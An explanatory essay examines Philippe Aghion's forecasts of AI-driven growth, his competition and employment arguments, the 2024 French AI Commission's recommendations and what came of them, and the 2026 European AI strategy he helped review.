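In a video speech to a Shanghai conference on 10 September 2026, Aghion raised his total to 1.08 points a year. According to Caixin Global's *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI’s Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion* (2026), he took the 0.68 from automated production and added at least 0.4 for AI's contribution to creativity and new knowledge.

He does not seem to have published a calculation behind the 0.4. In 2024 he and Bunel described the size of this effect as "difficult to quantify". By June 2026 he was putting it at 0.3 to 0.4 points, "forever", according to *Nobel Laureate Aghion steps into the ring* (Lin, 2026). Three months later he gave 0.4 as the minimum.

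Bergeaud's work on patents is the closest thing to direct evidence. He counts an American patent as using AI if it cites an academic paper on AI, and finds that the share of such patents rose from almost nothing before 2010 to about 5% in 2022. Later patents cite these AI patents nearly twice as often as other patents of the same type and month, or about one and a half times as often when he compares only patents that cite some academic literature. But three quarters of the AI patents are in computing, and ambitious inventors may simply be more likely to use AI. Bergeaud says his method cannot estimate how much AI adds to growth.

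The permanent increase in growth is poorly documented, but this part of the forecast matters most in the long run. Adding 0.68 points to annual growth for ten years makes the economy 7% more productive, with no further gain after that. If growth instead rises by 0.4 points permanently, the productivity gain is 4% after ten years, overtakes the temporary boost after 17 and reaches 22% after fifty. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in their review of generative AI. An ordinary innovation's boost to growth fades once the market is saturated, while an invention that improves research has a long-lasting effect.

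In Aghion's model of research, 0.4 points looks modest. If ideas get harder to find as fast as Jones and Tonetti assume (φ = −2), the elasticity is 0.5 and productivity rises in step with knowledge, AI has to take over only 0.6% of the remaining research tasks each year to add 0.4 points to long-run growth. Taking over 3% a year would add 2 points. The model doesn't show when growth would reach that rate, so these figures can't replace a ten-year forecast, but they do make "at least" reasonable.

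### Competition

Aghion calls 0.68 a lower bound because it leaves out new ideas. It also leaves out weak competition, which could make it too high.

Aghion bases his warning on the IT boom. According to 赵 (2026), in *诺奖得主阿吉翁：学校应保留部分“不用AI”的学习*, he said in Shanghai that IT raised American productivity growth between 1996 and 2005 while a few superstar firms grew quickly. Industries became more concentrated, the entry rate of new firms began to fall around 2000, and productivity growth then dropped. He argues that the superstars' expansion helped at first because better firms replaced worse ones, but later discouraged new firms, which had to expect a much stronger rival in every market. Aghion and Bunel blame lax competition policy. They also mention other possible explanations, including that statisticians miss some digital gains and that smartphones and social networks mostly improved entertainment.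 The 2008 financial crisis occurred during this period, so the American record is consistent with his explanation but doesn't prove it.

This time, big firms have been present from the start. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, and the market for AI chips is highly concentrated. New firms can still enter AI itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic have shown. Aghion is more worried about the computing power and data that every AI firm needs, because whoever controls them can decide who competes.

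But more competition doesn't always bring more innovation. Aghion is known for finding an inverted U, in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls. In his Nobel lecture, he names the two effects behind it, escaping competition and discouragement. Suppose two firms have equally good products, and whichever gets ahead will earn €15 million a year while the other earns nothing. If competition is weak, each earns €10 million a year while they are level, so getting ahead is worth an extra €5 million. If competition is fierce, each earns only €2 million, so getting ahead is worth an extra €13 million. Fierce competition therefore pushes level firms to innovate.

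More competition gives a firm that has already fallen behind less reason to catch up. Drawing level is worth €10 million when competition is weak but only €2 million when it is fierce, so fierce competition may lead the firm to give up. When competition is weak, laggards catch up and level firms rarely pull ahead, so most industries are level and more competition helps innovation. When it is already fierce, most industries have a clear leader and a discouraged follower, so more competition hurts innovation. The AI chip industry seems to have a clear leader, so by this logic, policies that make it cheaper to enter and catch up should do more good there than policies that only reduce profits.

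### Jobs in firms that adopt AI

Aghion expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys. In Barcelona in June 2026 he said AI was already having a "slightly positive effect" on the number of workers, according to Ara's *The Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion assures that AI will bring one percentage* (2026).

His main evidence comes from France. In *How different uses of AI shape labor demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) used data on firms' adoption of AI from 2017 to 2020. They compared the change at firms that adopted AI with the change over the same years at firms that had not (a difference-in-differences method). Employment and sales rose after adoption, and even occupations that other researchers had classed as replaceable by AI expanded. But employment changes depended on how firms used AI, with growth for uses such as IT security and declines for uses such as administrative work.

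The likely mechanism is that AI cuts costs, firms lower their prices, and customers buy more. A firm that needs 20% fewer hours for each unit must sell 25% more units to keep all its staff.

Some of those sales may come from competitors. If an adopter grows from 100 workers to 110 while its rival shrinks from 100 to 85, a difference-in-differences study would show a gain of 25 jobs for the adopter relative to its rival, even though the two firms together have lost 5. Results like the French ones therefore can't show whether AI raises employment across the economy. Adopters were also already larger and more productive, and might have grown anyway. The Banque de France (2026) found a pattern consistent with Aghion's in survey data from several countries, but warned that it was purely descriptive, because other things that go with AI use may also affect employment. The French data also end before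 generative AI became widely available.

French firms' own forecasts are less encouraging. The firms that Genre and Parpais studied expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. They also don't expect to cut their prices significantly, which is a real problem for Aghion's argument because it relies on lower prices to bring in extra customers. Firms might still win customers with better or newer products, and such forecasts are often wrong, but the survey is more recent than his data and covers the technology people are actually worried about.

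Young people seem to be doing worse than the totals suggest. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Both findings are compatible with Aghion's, because a firm can grow while hiring fewer beginners. Interest rates were also rising in late 2022, which may explain part of the fall in hiring.

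### Flexicurity and schools

Aghion's remedy for lost jobs is Denmark's "flexicurity". Firms can dismiss people easily, but anyone who loses a job gets generous unemployment benefits, state retraining and help finding new work. Lin reports that Aghion thinks Europe needs this more than ever because of AI. The policy fits his theory of growth well, because creative destruction requires workers to leave old firms for new ones, and flexicurity protects their incomes while they move without protecting the firms. In his Nobel lecture, he pointed out that Denmark's poverty rate is about 6%, compared with 18% in the United States, though the two countries differ in many other ways.

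The system works well for people who are made redundant, as long as there are new jobs to go to. It does much less for graduates who can't find a first job, and the evidence so far suggests that this may be the more common problem. Retraining is also expensive, and Aghion acknowledges that France already has a lot of public debt. He proposes that public spending grow more slowly than GDP and that the euro area borrow jointly to invest in education, research, AI and defence.

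He wants part of the school day to be free of AI, so that children learn to read, calculate and reason on their own before they start using it. In the Shanghai speech, 赵 reports, he added that schools should vet the AI tools pupils use and teach them about the risks. Otherwise, he warned, a whole generation may be unable to do sums independently or concentrate on reading. He gave no experimental evidence for this, but it follows from his view that school mainly teaches people how to learn, which they will need if they have to change occupation several times. He also wants society to value manual work and soft skills more, since he thinks people will need both more than before.

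## What did he propose for AI policy in France and Europe, and what came of it?

Aghion had already put many of these ideas to the French government. In September 2023, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up an AI Commission to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". Aghion co-chaired it with Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure in Paris. They handed their report to President Macron on 13 March 2024. The English version, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), contains 25 recommendations, an estimate of how much AI could add to French output, and a fairly relaxed view of AI's worst risks.

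### Who sat on the Commission

The Commission had fifteen members, including the co-chairs, and fifteen rapporteurs, one of them Aghion's co-author Simon Bunel. They met every week, heard from about 600 experts and interested parties, and consulted some 7,000 members of the public through a government app. The members approved the report overall but called it a majority consensus, so Aghion may not agree with every line.

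Several of the Commission's members had ties to companies with a direct interest in the outcome. Arthur Mensch ran Mistral AI, France's best-known developer of language models, and Cédric O, a former digital minister, was a shareholder in it. Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, and Joëlle Barral worked at Google DeepMind. Others came from industrial companies, universities and a trade union. All served in a personal capacity, but Mistral stood to gain from three of their recommendations: public investment in French AI firms, a tax credit for training models and support for open models. People who train models know what it costs and where the obstacles are, but the Commission had no member known mainly for work on catastrophic risk to balance them.

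### The plan and its cost

The Commission asked for about €5 billion a year in public money for five years, or 0.3% of public spending. France had previously committed about €3 billion over eight years. The listed costs of the 25 recommendations add up to €27.4 billion, so the actual figure is closer to €5.5 billion a year.

Two weeks after delivering the report, the co-chairs presented it to members of both houses of parliament. According to the transcript, which parliament's science and technology office published as *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), Bouverot singled out seven recommendations as particularly important:

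| Priority | Main proposal | Public cost over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Public debates, AI in all university courses, retraining for workers | €1.43bn |
| Investment | A €10bn "France & AI" fund | €3.6bn |
| Computing power | More data centres in France and Europe | €1bn |
| Personal data | Easier access, especially to health data | €16m |
| Culture | A platform linking AI developers with owners of cultural data | €35m |
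| Public research | An "AI exception" to administrative rules, and higher pay | about €1bn |
| World governance | A World AI Organisation | €300m |

(The research figure is an inference, because the report prints the wrong label beside that amount.)

These seven priorities account for only 27% of the money. The Commission wanted to spend €9.5 billion on bringing AI into public administration, health care and schools, and €7.7 billion on a European industry for AI chips. A further €2.6 billion would have helped French businesses adopt AI.

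Large companies would supply €7 billion of the investment fund and the state €3 billion. Aghion told parliament that France needed money from its big companies because, unlike America, it has no large pension funds to invest in young firms. In 2022, venture capitalists put $2.8 billion into AI in France and $56.8 billion in the United States. Relative to the size of its economy, America still invested three or four times as much as France, so the Commission wanted France to at least triple its investment.

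The gap in computing power was even wider. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon bought 400,000 AI chips in 2023, while European companies bought a few thousand. The Commission proposed that Europeans jointly order computing time and that governments guarantee companies building data centres a minimum level of use. Developers would get the tax credit only if they trained their models on computers in France. The public cost would be low because private companies would pay for most of the buildings and chips.

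Aghion wanted data regulators to check more after the fact and less in advance. Medical researchers needed prior authorisation from the CNIL, France's data protection authority, to use some health records. The Commission proposed abolishing some of these authorisations and giving the CNIL a duty to support innovation as well as privacy. That would speed up research, but later checks can't undo a leak of medical records.

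The most ambitious proposal was a World AI Organisation, in which governments and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats and researchers, companies, local authorities and public-interest groups would share the rest. It would set binding standards for AI systems, define how to audit them, and review the state of knowledge about AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A separate international fund would spend €500 million a year on free AI services and independent research, and companies with large computing centres would offer 1% of their capacity to developing countries.

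### The gain to French output

The Commission estimated that AI could add €250–420 billion to France's annual GDP by 2034, about as much as all of French industry produces. It used the historical comparison from the previous section, in which AI would add 0.8 percentage points to annual growth if it matches the American IT boom and 1.3 if it matches the effect of electricity in Europe.

France expected to grow by 1.35% a year without this boost, enough to make its economy 14% larger after ten years. Adding 0.8 points a year would make it 24% larger, and adding 1.3 would make it 30% larger. With a starting GDP of about €2,700 billion, the extra output would be roughly €250 billion in the first case and €420 billion in the second. The claim that AI could double France's growth rate holds only at the top of this range, since the lower figure raises growth by 60%. With Acemoglu's estimate, the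 gain would be about €20–30 billion.

The bigger problem is that the estimate covers what AI might add with or without the Commission's plan. French companies can buy American AI, and many already do. To justify €27 billion of public spending, the Commission needed to estimate how much less France would gain if the government did nothing. Instead, it cited the growth in wealth per head between 2001 and 2022, which was 29% in the United States and 14% in France, and attributed much of the gap to digital technology. It also compared staying out of AI with China's withdrawal from foreign trade before the industrial revolution. That comparison seems weak, because nobody in France was proposing to keep AI out.

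### What the Commission thought about risk

The Commission divided AI's risks into three groups: errors and bias, malicious use, and risks to society as a whole, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. In its view, "today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity". More powerful systems might one day pose such a threat, but the members thought this too hypothetical to guide policy and called only for vigilance. They did expect machines to gradually surpass people in many areas.

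A counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), objected that the Commission had set aside many experts' warnings without justification. This criticism is largely fair. The Commission did give reasons for thinking that the AI of early 2024 was safe. For example, it cited a RAND study to argue that language models made biological weapons no easier to produce than an online search did. But the experts were mainly warning about future systems, and the Commission said little about those except that it expected gradual progress. AI has since gone from unreliable arithmetic to solving open problems in mathematics in under three years.

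The Commission also misidentified the warning it was answering. It described a declaration by 60 experts and celebrities that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in a footnote it identified this as the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The sentence about extinction comes from a separate statement that the Center for AI Safety published two months later. Hundreds of people signed that statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

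The budget reflects the same priorities. The Commission wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced AI systems, partly to spot new dangers, but allotted only €15 million over five years to all evaluation of AI, about 0.05% of the plan.

At the hearing, the co-chairs spoke about more immediate risks. Asked about deepfakes, Bouverot suggested watermarks, penalties for fraudulent use and teaching children from nursery school on to question what they see. She said society had noticed the risks of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake. She wanted to apply the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament had just passed, as simply as possible. Aghion said the main danger was missing the AI revolution, because countries that had stayed out of earlier ones had become poorer and fallen under foreign domination. Neither co-chair mentioned extinction or loss of control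 over AI, but no lawmaker asked about them.

One deputy, Alexandre Sabatou, doubted that the plan's €25 billion over five years could reduce the dominance of the American giants when OpenAI alone was worth over €100 billion. Aghion replied that public money should draw in private money, as it had when France built its railways. Sabatou later asked how France could build a chip industry when Nvidia had spent €7.4 billion on research in 2023. Aghion did not answer directly, though he had already told another lawmaker that Europe should aim for the next generations of chips. The Commission had warned against endlessly chasing the leaders and preferred trying to win in a few parts of the industry.

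### What France did next

The large increase in public spending never came. Borne had left office two months before the Commission finished, Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024, and the next governments were mostly looking for savings. At the March hearing, a senator was already asking about announced cuts to research and higher education. Aghion had argued that AI would pay for itself through growth. He had also called for cross-party support that would outlast changes of government, but did not get it.

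More came of the Commission's proposals on computing power. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion in private investment pledges, mainly for data centres, with some spread over many years. The Commission had recommended this direction, but it is hard to say how much its report contributed. France could also offer investors plentiful low-carbon nuclear electricity, and companies were building data centres all over the world.

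Bpifrance, the public investment bank, said at about the same time that it would put up to €10 billion into AI by 2029. That matches the size of the "France & AI" fund the Commission recommended, but the Commission had wanted large companies to provide most of the money. I count this recommendation as partly adopted.

On training, the €400 million that Macron announced in May 2024 for a group of university AI centres cannot clearly be credited to the Commission. According to its report, the competition to choose those centres was already open when the Commission was writing. The "AI cafés", where members of the public try out AI and discuss it, have a clearer link to the report, which proposed them by name. Gilles Babinet, a member of the Commission, helped to launch them as co-chair of the national digital council.

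The report probably had its most direct effect on international policy, though it did not lead to the summit, which France had agreed to host before the Commission finished its work. Macron made Bouverot his special envoy for the summit, where governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million. Martin Tisné, another member of the Commission, led the fund. The idea closely resembles the international fund the Commission proposed, although $400 million is much less than €500 million every year, and Tisné might have pursued it without the report.

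The summit ended with a non-binding declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign, and it did not create a World AI Organisation. The Commission had proposed starting with a coalition of like-minded countries, but binding standards would have little effect without the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

France also set up INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and safety, shortly before the summit. It brings together existing public bodies, which fits the Commission's view that a single French AI safety office should not take over the work of specialised regulators. But Britain and the United States had announced their own safety institutes in 2023, so France might well have done the same without the report.

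In November 2025 the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, published a review of the country's AI strategy. The auditors credited the strategy with strengthening research and start-ups, but found it had done too little to spread AI through businesses, public services and education. The Commission had wanted to spend nearly half of its budget on this. Aghion's estimate of 0.68 points of extra growth also depends on companies across the economy using AI, so this may have been the worst part of the plan to neglect.

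### The European strategy of 2026

By 2026 Aghion was addressing Europe as a whole. On 14 September a group of economists, former politicians and computer scientists published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). According to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), they warned that the EU could become irrevocably dependent on "a handful of foreign governments and individuals". They wanted decisive action before the end of the year.

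Aghion was one of fourteen people on the project's Senior Expert Council. Other members included Margrethe Vestager, who used to run EU competition policy, Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, and the Oxford computer scientist Marta Kwiatkowska. Acemoglu was also a member, although his forecast of AI's effect on growth is a tenth of Aghion's. A separate team led the drafting, while the council reviewed drafts and, apart from its industry members, shared the decisions on content. The group says that the strategy is not a consensus document and that being listed does not imply endorsement of all of it.

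The group starts from the view that Europe needs guaranteed access to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems available at any time. Europe could build these systems or secure access to foreign ones, and the strategy concentrates on foreign ones because building them would be so expensive. In *Evropa a špičková AI*, Nič (2026) reports the group's estimate that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about €800 billion in the first three years. If countries paid in proportion to GDP, France's share would be roughly €45 billion a year, about nine times the annual amount the Commission had asked for.

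Even securing access would take a lot of construction. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and the target is 15% by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*. Tripling Europe's capacity would not be enough, because world capacity is growing. If world capacity doubles by 2030, Europe will need six times what it has today, and if it quadruples, twelve times. Data centres in Europe would also not guarantee access if American companies still owned the models running in them.

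For that, Europe needs something to bargain with. Stanciuc reports that the group wants an alliance of willing member states to use Europe's hold on parts of the AI supply chain, above all the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. Manufacturers of the most advanced chips need these machines, so a threat to withhold them would be serious. But withholding them would also reduce Europe's own supply of chips, and America could retaliate by cutting off the models Europe wants. The Dutch government, which issues the export licences, would also have to agree. The threat is probably most useful for deterring others from cutting Europe off first.

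*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* puts much more emphasis on safety than the French report did. It lists AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems among the threats facing Europe, and protecting against such shocks is one of its main aims. Industry also had less influence. A few industry experts commented on drafts but had no vote or veto, whereas Mensch and LeCun were full members of the French Commission. Bengio, who signed the statement on extinction, was on the council.

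In 2024 Aghion co-chaired a commission that thought catastrophic risks from AI too hypothetical to shape policy, and in 2026 he put his name to a strategy that treats them as a reason to act within months. This doesn't prove that he changed his mind about those risks. He may have joined mainly for the economics, and AI had become far more capable in the meantime.

The group left out how to help businesses adopt AI and how to share the gains, though it called both important. For Aghion these are large omissions, because he expects most of the growth over the next decade to come from adoption. Nič liked that the strategy is sober and doesn't call for a European ChatGPT. He also said that the Czech Republic and the EU already have many strategies, and that it is hard to find signs of anyone following them. What happened to the French plan gives his doubts some support.

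### New entrants, state aid and workers

In Brussels in November 2026, Aghion addressed some of what the strategy had left out. He urged the EU to encourage new companies in the AI market, relax its limits on state aid and increase protection for workers whose jobs technology disrupts, according to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026).

He had made much the same case at a French parliamentary hearing in 2024. He complained that competition authorities tend to block government support for particular industries, while governments that support an industry tend to neglect competition. He wanted to combine the two, through subsidies that help new firms enter and an extension of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on dominant online platforms, to the whole AI industry. He also praised Denmark's flexicurity.

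By Aghion's own theory, looser rules on state aid risk protecting the incumbents he blames for Europe's slow growth. Governments find it easier to subsidise large established companies, which have lobbyists and many employees, than firms that barely exist yet. Looser rules would also favour countries with money to spend, so France, with its heavy public debt, might gain less than Germany. Joint European funding, which Aghion also supports, would avoid that imbalance between countries but could still protect incumbents.

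His view of what Europe should build has changed more. In 2024 the Commission wrote that France could not "just use AI systems developed elsewhere", but rejected self-sufficiency as an illusion. The 2026 strategy accepts that Europe will mostly use foreign frontier models and aims to prevent anyone from cutting off its access to them.
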